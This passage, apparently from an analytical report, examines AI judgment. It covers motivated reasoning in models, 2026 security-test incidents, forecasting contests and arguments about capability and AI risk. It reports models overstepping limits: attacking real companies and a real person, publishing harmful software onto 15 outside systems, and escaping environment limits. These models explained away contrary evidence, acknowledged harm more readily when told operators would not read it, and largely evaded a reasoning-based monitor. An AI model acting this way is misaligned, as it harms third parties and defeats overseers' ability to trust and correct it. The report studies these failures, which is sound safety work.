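Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 50 per cent, the professor's choice 20 per cent, and the other two options 15 per cent each. If the professor is right 80 per cent of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of his choice to 75 per cent. The model should then switch to his choice, and its only fault would be leaving him out of its explanation.

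A cue might also work like an anchor. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a die roll picked the suggested option. If the model had been using the cue as evidence, the cue should no longer affect its answer.

Evidence or an anchor can influence a model's answer without the model aiming at a conclusion. If the model produces a different and weaker argument for the same option each time someone disproves its last one, it is probably aiming at that option. Gemini's change of argument about the salt flat seems to fit this pattern, as does the invented cosine, which changed with whatever answer the user suggested.

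When a model reasons toward a particular answer, it may not be because anyone wants that answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case "motivated reasoning", but they could not explain why the model used the user's answer. It may have been built to agree with people, or it may have had no other basis for an answer. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the user suggest 4 and add that she hopes she is wrong, because 4 would lose her a bet. A model that favours whatever pleases the user should then move away from 4, while one that merely follows the suggested number should stay with it.

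The word "motivated" fits best when the pull toward a conclusion comes from training rather than the prompt. Howe and Carroll found that rewarding a model for behaviour that its later instructions forbid can lead it to find arguments for not following those instructions. A reward is not a desire in the human sense, but unlike a professor's remark in a prompt, it biases the model's reasoning toward a particular result even when the prompt changes.

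### Whether newer models do it less

In both families where Young tested an older and a newer model, the newer one disclosed more. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8 per cent in R1 to 89.9 per cent in V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's from 56.3 per cent in QwQ-32B to 68.3 per cent in Qwen3.5-27B. Parameter count explained almost none of the differences in disclosure rate among the 12 models.

Their accuracy without cues explains more. By Young's published figures, a model's accuracy correlates with its rate of disclosure at about 0.69, or 0.75 with the other scoring method. With only 12 models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Both figures are much higher than the near-zero correlations between intelligence and myside bias in people, though disclosing a cue is a different skill from being impartial. More accurate models also tend to have been trained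 more recently, which may be the real cause of their higher disclosure.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that models that reason at length contradicted themselves least often, but rates did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning contradicted itself on 1.84 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.45 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Letting the newer model reason at greater length slightly increased its contradictions, because it made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no" instead of declining questions it could not answer.

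The kind of training seems to matter more than the model's age. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that exploited a cue, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. By contrast, Arcuschin and colleagues cite later work by Turpin and colleagues in which fine-tuning models to mention such influences cut undetected cases from 88 to 6 per cent.

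The trend is harder to establish for the strongest current models because several developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. A summary can omit a cue that appears in the full text.

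## Judgment observed in real incidents and forecasting contests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In some cases, investigators have published what the model wrote to itself as it worked. The cases therefore provide evidence about judgment during a long task, rather than in answers to a psychologist's questions.

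### Explaining away the evidence

Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's computers. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in these tests.

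In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems then installed. Early on, it came across a protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that going ahead on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 per cent of the results. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

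This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the model in the incident had a reason to expect a simulation and the fresh copies did not. But even a reasonable starting belief should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees seven independent details that are each twice as likely on the real internet. The odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation become 99 to 128, so it should think the real internet more likely. Details that a good simulation would also contain are weaker evidence, but Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test to find out where it was.

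Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 per cent of answers, but by the time it published the software it almost never did. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 2 per cent or less when asked to justify going ahead.

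An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the entire internet. It classified 31 per cent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 per cent for a separate copy. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was trying to work out at the time whether its surroundings were real.

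Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed the incident with a notice saying that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model acted against the company fell from 69 to 23 per cent. A stronger note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently failed to question a convenient assumption. That is careless, but it is less like motivated reasoning than repeatedly explaining away contrary evidence.

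In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The laboratory evidence of after-the-fact justification is another reason to be cautious about such statements.

### Acting one way and answering another

Mythos 5 also tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The person had nothing to do with the test, and AISI (2026) says the attempt did no real-world harm.

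Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case in a simulator. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 statements indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked separately, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once about four statements had been added. Yet it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16. It usually stopped only when they also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

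Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the person was real.

Asking a model directly about harm also makes it consider harm, which it may not do while it works. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of the gap may therefore come from a missing cue, as in the human studies where ability helps only when something signals that it is needed.

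Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments when asked whether the person was real. In 90 per cent of its answers it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the owner was invented or automated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34 per cent it used the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the person it was targeting must be part of the exercise.

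Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

### Trust, persistence, role-play or motivated reasoning

Trust in the instructions helps explain why the models in Anthropic's incidents began by assuming they were in a simulation. Much of their training also takes place in mock environments, where that assumption is correct. Trust in the instructions explains less about the AISI case, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it does not explain why Mythos 5 kept going after acknowledging possible harm.

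There is stronger evidence that the models were too intent on finishing the task. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three steps of its own work followed the reminder. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every trial within four steps of losing its original target. A configuration error had left AISI's own tasks without an apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that this pushed the models toward transgressive solutions.

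The models may also have been playing a hacker in a game and treating everyone they met as a character. Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", and it could have answered differently if questioned outside the game. But playing a hacker cannot explain how the model behaved when Anthropic tested it on simulated programming and data work with no hacking exercise. It tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60 per cent of those runs.

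Motivated reasoning is compatible with excessive persistence, because the wish to finish, or its equivalent in a model, could be the motive. The one-sided errors fit motivated reasoning well. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent). That looks more like adjusting an answer to its audience than honest confusion, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

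The models could also have learned a fixed habit of calling their surroundings simulated. To test whether the goal or the habit explains a model's judgment, researchers could show it the same kinds of evidence but give it a harmless task that it is allowed to finish only if its surroundings are real, such as placing an order with a real shop. If the model then judged its surroundings to be real, its goal would be influencing its judgment. If it still called them simulated, habit would be the better explanation.

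### Rates and differences between models

An incident shows that a lapse can happen, but not how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* gives 10 of 122 runs across several models, which would leave one in the other 79. These rates come from a single faulty test with safeguards switched off. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but the model probably had no comparable opportunity in most of them, so using that total to estimate how common lapses are would be just as misleading.

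Simulated scenarios allow a better comparison between models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
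| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32 |

The rate fell sharply in Claude models after Mythos 5 and rose with each newer OpenAI model, so neither release date nor capability alone predicts it. Both trends are uncertain. The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They wrote that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was shown were fabricated, so it might act differently where it thought the consequences were real.

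Capability can also increase harm without making judgment worse. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, their main stated reason was a practical obstacle. Suppose two models would each attack in 40 per cent of cases if nothing stopped them, but one can overcome the obstacles in 10 per cent of those cases and the other in 80 per cent. The first would carry out an attack in 4 per cent of all cases and the second in 32 per cent, although their judgment is equally bad.

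Training seems to affect how biased a model's reasoning is. Anthropic took Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained another version on more tasks that reward appropriate restraint, including impossible ones where the model should accept failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Most older Claude models scored higher than both, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. These scores are evidence that biased reasoning does not naturally grow with capability.

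### Beliefs scored against events

Forecasting contests test judgment under much easier conditions. The question is explicit, the forecaster has no other task to finish, and the outcome later shows who was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks people and AI systems (called bots) for the probability of events such as a company filing to sell shares by a certain date.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against a team of professionals is:

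100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

Suppose the bots forecast a 60 per cent chance of an event and the professionals forecast 70. The bots lose 15.4 points if the event happens and gain 28.8 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70 per cent, the bots lose about 2 points on average, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes. The penalty for overconfidence can be large. A forecaster who gives an event a 1 per cent chance when her rival gives it 10 loses 230 points to the rival if it happens.

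The score therefore rewards calibration, which means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster could be well calibrated by giving every event the average chance, but the score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of leading bots against ten professionals:

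| Contest | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 82 per cent of the probability that the professionals assigned it. A score of −0.26 would mean 99.7 per cent, and the professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

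This result is about the best systems, which often combine several models with news searches. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

Metaculus also runs its own bots, all with nearly the same prompt. The prompt requires them to describe how the event could happen and how it could fail to happen before they give a probability, which is a simple way of considering the opposite. In spring 2026, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set to reason at length averaged 8.9 points against the other Metaculus bots, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary version. For GPT-5.2, the averages were 8.6 and 6.5. The margins of error overlap, but longer reasoning looks more useful here than it did in the management decisions Kraishan studied.

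In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to AFP. No AI had won it before. A month earlier, when a bot was already in the lead, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thought AI forecasters were close to human performance. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. Following a good public estimate is a sensible way to forecast,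 but it is weak evidence of independent judgment.

Accurate beliefs also don't guarantee good choices. Mythos 5 put the chance that the company was real at 5 per cent and went ahead with the attack. Suppose that attacking a real company would do 100 times as much harm as finishing the exercise would do good. The expected harm would then be more than five times the expected benefit, so the decision would have been wrong even if the estimate had been perfectly calibrated.

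### Work without an answer key

Forecasts eventually get a definite score, but much professional work never does. METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026).

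Both can be right, because a model can improve at two kinds of task while the gap between them grows. If its success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent on checkable tasks and from 30 to 45 per cent on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 20 to 45 percentage points. A slower rise on open-ended tasks could come from weaker judgment, but also from missing context or from graders who disagree about what good work is.

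Graders of open-ended work may also have to rely on the model's own account of what it did. To test how much such an account can mislead, Anthropic ran an AI monitor over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could see only the actions and their results.

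## Capability and rationality in arguments about AI risk

Although Mythos 5 judged its situation badly, its harmful software ended up on 15 outside systems. Writers on AI risk are mostly concerned with systems far more capable than Mythos 5, so they must make assumptions about how judgment changes as capability grows. Some expect capable systems to pursue their goals consistently and effectively, which would make a system with the wrong goal very dangerous. Others expect capability to bring wisdom or good values, which would make a very capable system unlikely to have a terrible goal.

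### Why inconsistency can be expensive

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave like a rational economic agent, one that follows expected utility theory. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't win games while off, and to acquire resources that could help it win more.

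He expects this because inconsistent preferences are costly. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will always pay $10 to swap a ticket for one it likes better. It starts with a ticket to Chicago. A trader offers New York, then Memphis, then Chicago again, and the agent accepts each time, ending up with the ticket it started with and $30 less. After 100 rounds it has lost $3,000 without ever making a trade it disliked. This scheme, called a money pump, can't work on an agent that gives each city a fixed value, because no set of fixed values can rank Memphis above New York, New York above Chicago, and Chicago above Memphis.

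The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued similarly that agents with very different goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones, such as continuing to exist and gathering resources. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, including skill at planning and prediction. A more intelligent system in this sense is better at pursuing its goals by definition, so findings about people with high IQs cannot refute that claim. They are relevant to whether systems that score ever higher on difficult tasks will be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

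Bostrom also doubts that money pumps give every agent a strong reason to be consistent, because they work only if someone is clever enough to exploit the inconsistency. An agent that expects no such opponent, or has a policy of never betting, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

### Why intelligence might not bring good values

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) traces the hope that intelligence leads to goodness back to Socrates, who argued that nobody knowingly does wrong. Some modern philosophers hold that there are moral facts, and that any rational agent who understands them will be motivated to act on them. On this view, a more intelligent machine might be better at discovering what is right and more inclined to do it.

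Bostrom replies that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Skill at planning is useful whether the aim is to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi. Even if there are moral facts that would move a fully rational agent, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever is needed to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preferences may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays.

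The thesis has small exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal. It is also a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't rule out a correlation between capability and good values in the systems that companies build. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and point out that capable models that never had that training, or had it removed, don't agree as well.

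People who infer that a machine is moral because it is intelligent may therefore be roughly right about today's models, but for the wrong reason. Myers and Everett warn that this trust would be misplaced if a company cut back on safety training, because the model would seem as clever as before. Studies of how people judge one another give some reason to expect people to make this inference. Impressions of competence and warmth often go together, as in the halo effect, and people judge those who act immorally to be less competent. But one study found that people associated immorality with superhuman mental ability gained through brain technology, so a machine's intelligence could also make people more suspicious of it.

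### Inconsistent but effective

The weak link between intelligence and some kinds of rationality in people counts against both assumptions. Intelligent people still make choices that depend on wording, so a high score on difficult tasks doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. If intelligence doesn't make people much less one-sided about politics, it doesn't reliably make them wise either. On values, the finding is a weaker objection than orthogonality, because the studies measured how well people reasoned, not whether their aims were good.

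An unwise system can still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies consistently. Suppose one system has a capability of 100 and applies half of it to its goal, while another has 400 and applies 30 per cent. Their effectiveness is 50 and 120, so the less consistent system is more than twice as effective.

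A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's post, makes a related objection. The conclusion that people are safe from a powerful but inconsistent AI depends on the assumption that an agent can only be harmed by a more consistent one, but people are probably less single-minded than most of the animals they have driven to extinction.

### Whether costly inconsistency gets corrected

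Human inconsistency may be a poor guide to AI if something removes inconsistency from machines. Omohundro thinks competition does this to some extent, because rivals look for an agent's irrational habits and exploit them. Rivals can only exploit the weaknesses they find, but he expects a system that can rewrite itself to remove any weakness it has the resources to fix.

Training could have the same effect without any self-improvement. Developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests, and a model that switches plans halfway through a program will often fail them. Even rare slips add up over a long task. A model with a 99 per cent chance of staying on track at each step gets through 100 steps without a slip 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent, it does so 90 per cent of the time. Developers who want models to finish long tasks therefore have a strong reason to train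 them to stay on track, or to recover when they slip.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) accepts that there is some pressure toward consistency but doubts that it leads all the way to an agent with a single overriding goal. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas but now has to value bananas, oranges and pears the same. The repair helps a little, since a trader can now charge the entity for two swaps per round instead of three, but it is still a money pump. Grace thinks that repairs like this are probably rarer than ones that work.

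She also points out that a system can be useful without being consistent in Omohundro's sense. A household robot could run on a huge number of simple rules for what to do in each situation. It would reliably tidy the house, but would not tend to look for new ways to do so or to make itself more consistent. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them.

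Sohl-Dickstein goes further than Grace, proposing in his "hot mess theory" that agents become less consistent as they become more intelligent. To test this, he asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five scientists ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals. Within each of the four kinds of entity, those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less consistent.

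This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein partly acknowledges. The raters agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about consistency, and an intelligent creature may look inconsistent only because its plans are hard to follow. One of his results even fits Omohundro's argument. The raters judged animals to be much more consistent than AI models of the same level of intelligence, and he suggests this may be because evolution favours creatures that put their intelligence to use.

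### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same question many times, and divided the error into a part that stays the same from one attempt to the next and a part that doesn't:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

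Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100:

| The model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 and 120 equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

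The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the one that always answers 110 makes the same mistake every time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about how an AI should behave. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

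Their clearest result is that models had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer, and on programming tasks that took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but a larger share of their error came from inconsistency. This controls for difficulty but doesn't show that reasoning for longer causes the inconsistency. A question may have more wrong answers reachable by a long argument than by a short one. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning instead, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

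In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had less bias and less variance. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, it can rise even as total error falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 15 and 25, total error falls from 100 to 40 while error-incoherence rises from 40 to 62.5 per cent.

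Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, training very small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

Averaging several of o4-mini's attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four answers would cut the mean squared error of the model that alternates between 90 and 110 from 100 to 25, but wouldn't change the error of the model that always answers 110. An agent usually can't average its actions, though, because actions such as sending an email have no average.

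Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable systems doing complex work will tend to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. A system trained toward a badly chosen goal could become very capable and consistently wrong.

### What the measure leaves out

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, yet it would make hardly any errors and so wouldn't be a hot mess in the ordinary sense. In the comments, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

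Another objection is that consistent errors need not come from a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has an error-incoherence of 0, but it isn't pursuing anything. Randomness isn't always a fault. As a commenter notes, the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, and a measure that allows only one right move would count this as inconsistency. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistency covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

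The critics also think the results on size are weaker than the study's summary suggests. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three comparisons. But those two are his survey of colleagues and the experiment with very small networks. The third, which used actual language models, had mixed results. His more cautious claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, is well supported.

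Their disagreement about deception is harder to settle. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted result. The critics answer that such a model would behave well while anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, because the consistent errors would appear once the model acted on its goal, but a benchmark taken before then would contain only its ordinary mistakes. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about how models fail when they honestly attempt hard tasks, but poor evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal.

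### More consistent preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to have found the opposite of a hot mess, with more capable models having more consistent preferences. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for circular preferences like the one about the three cities. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent, and it fell as general capability rose.

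Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they prefer, while Hägele and colleagues mostly asked them to solve problems. A model can have a settled preference but act on it erratically. Mazeika and colleagues also combined many answers to each pair of options, presented in both orders, before checking for circular preferences. Combining them removes much of the variation between attempts, as averaging did for o4-mini.

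More recent evidence suggests that the consistency is fragile. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) had models compare statements that varied by degrees, arranged in 100 series or "ladders", and found less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues had reported. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6 per cent. Whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size. It therefore seems too early to conclude that capability alone gives models stable values. Even perfectly consistent values would not be evidence of good ones, since an agent that ranked every outcome by the number of paperclips would never have a circular preference.

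### Which dangers depend on consistency

Some of the dangers that people fear from AI require a system to keep to one goal for a long time, but many don't:

| Scenario | What the system would need |
|---|---|
| It works for months toward a goal of its own and hides this from its developers | A goal that stays the same over time, and good judgment about when to act |
| Its developer rewards it for selling loans, and it learns to mislead borrowers | Consistent pursuit of a badly chosen target |
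| It attacks a real company because it has convinced itself that the company is simulated | Poor judgment and enough skill to succeed |
| Thousands of officials rely on copies of it, and every copy underestimates the same risk | Poor judgment of the same kind in every copy |
| A criminal tells it to break into a hospital's computers | Neither a lasting goal nor poor judgment, only skill and obedience |

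Evidence that models are inconsistent is therefore most reassuring about the risk of a model carrying out a long secret plan, although a model could succeed without being fully consistent. It is no reassurance about a criminal using a model, because the criminal supplies the goal and can try again if the model fails.

The officials would be safer with a model whose mistakes varied. If each copy missed the risk at random, some officials would get a warning and could alert the others. With a shared bias, every copy would miss it, and asking the same model again wouldn't help. Two answers from the model that gives 90 and 110 equally often will differ half the time, so the user can see that something is wrong. The model that always answers 110 repeats the same mistake, so the user needs a different source to find it.
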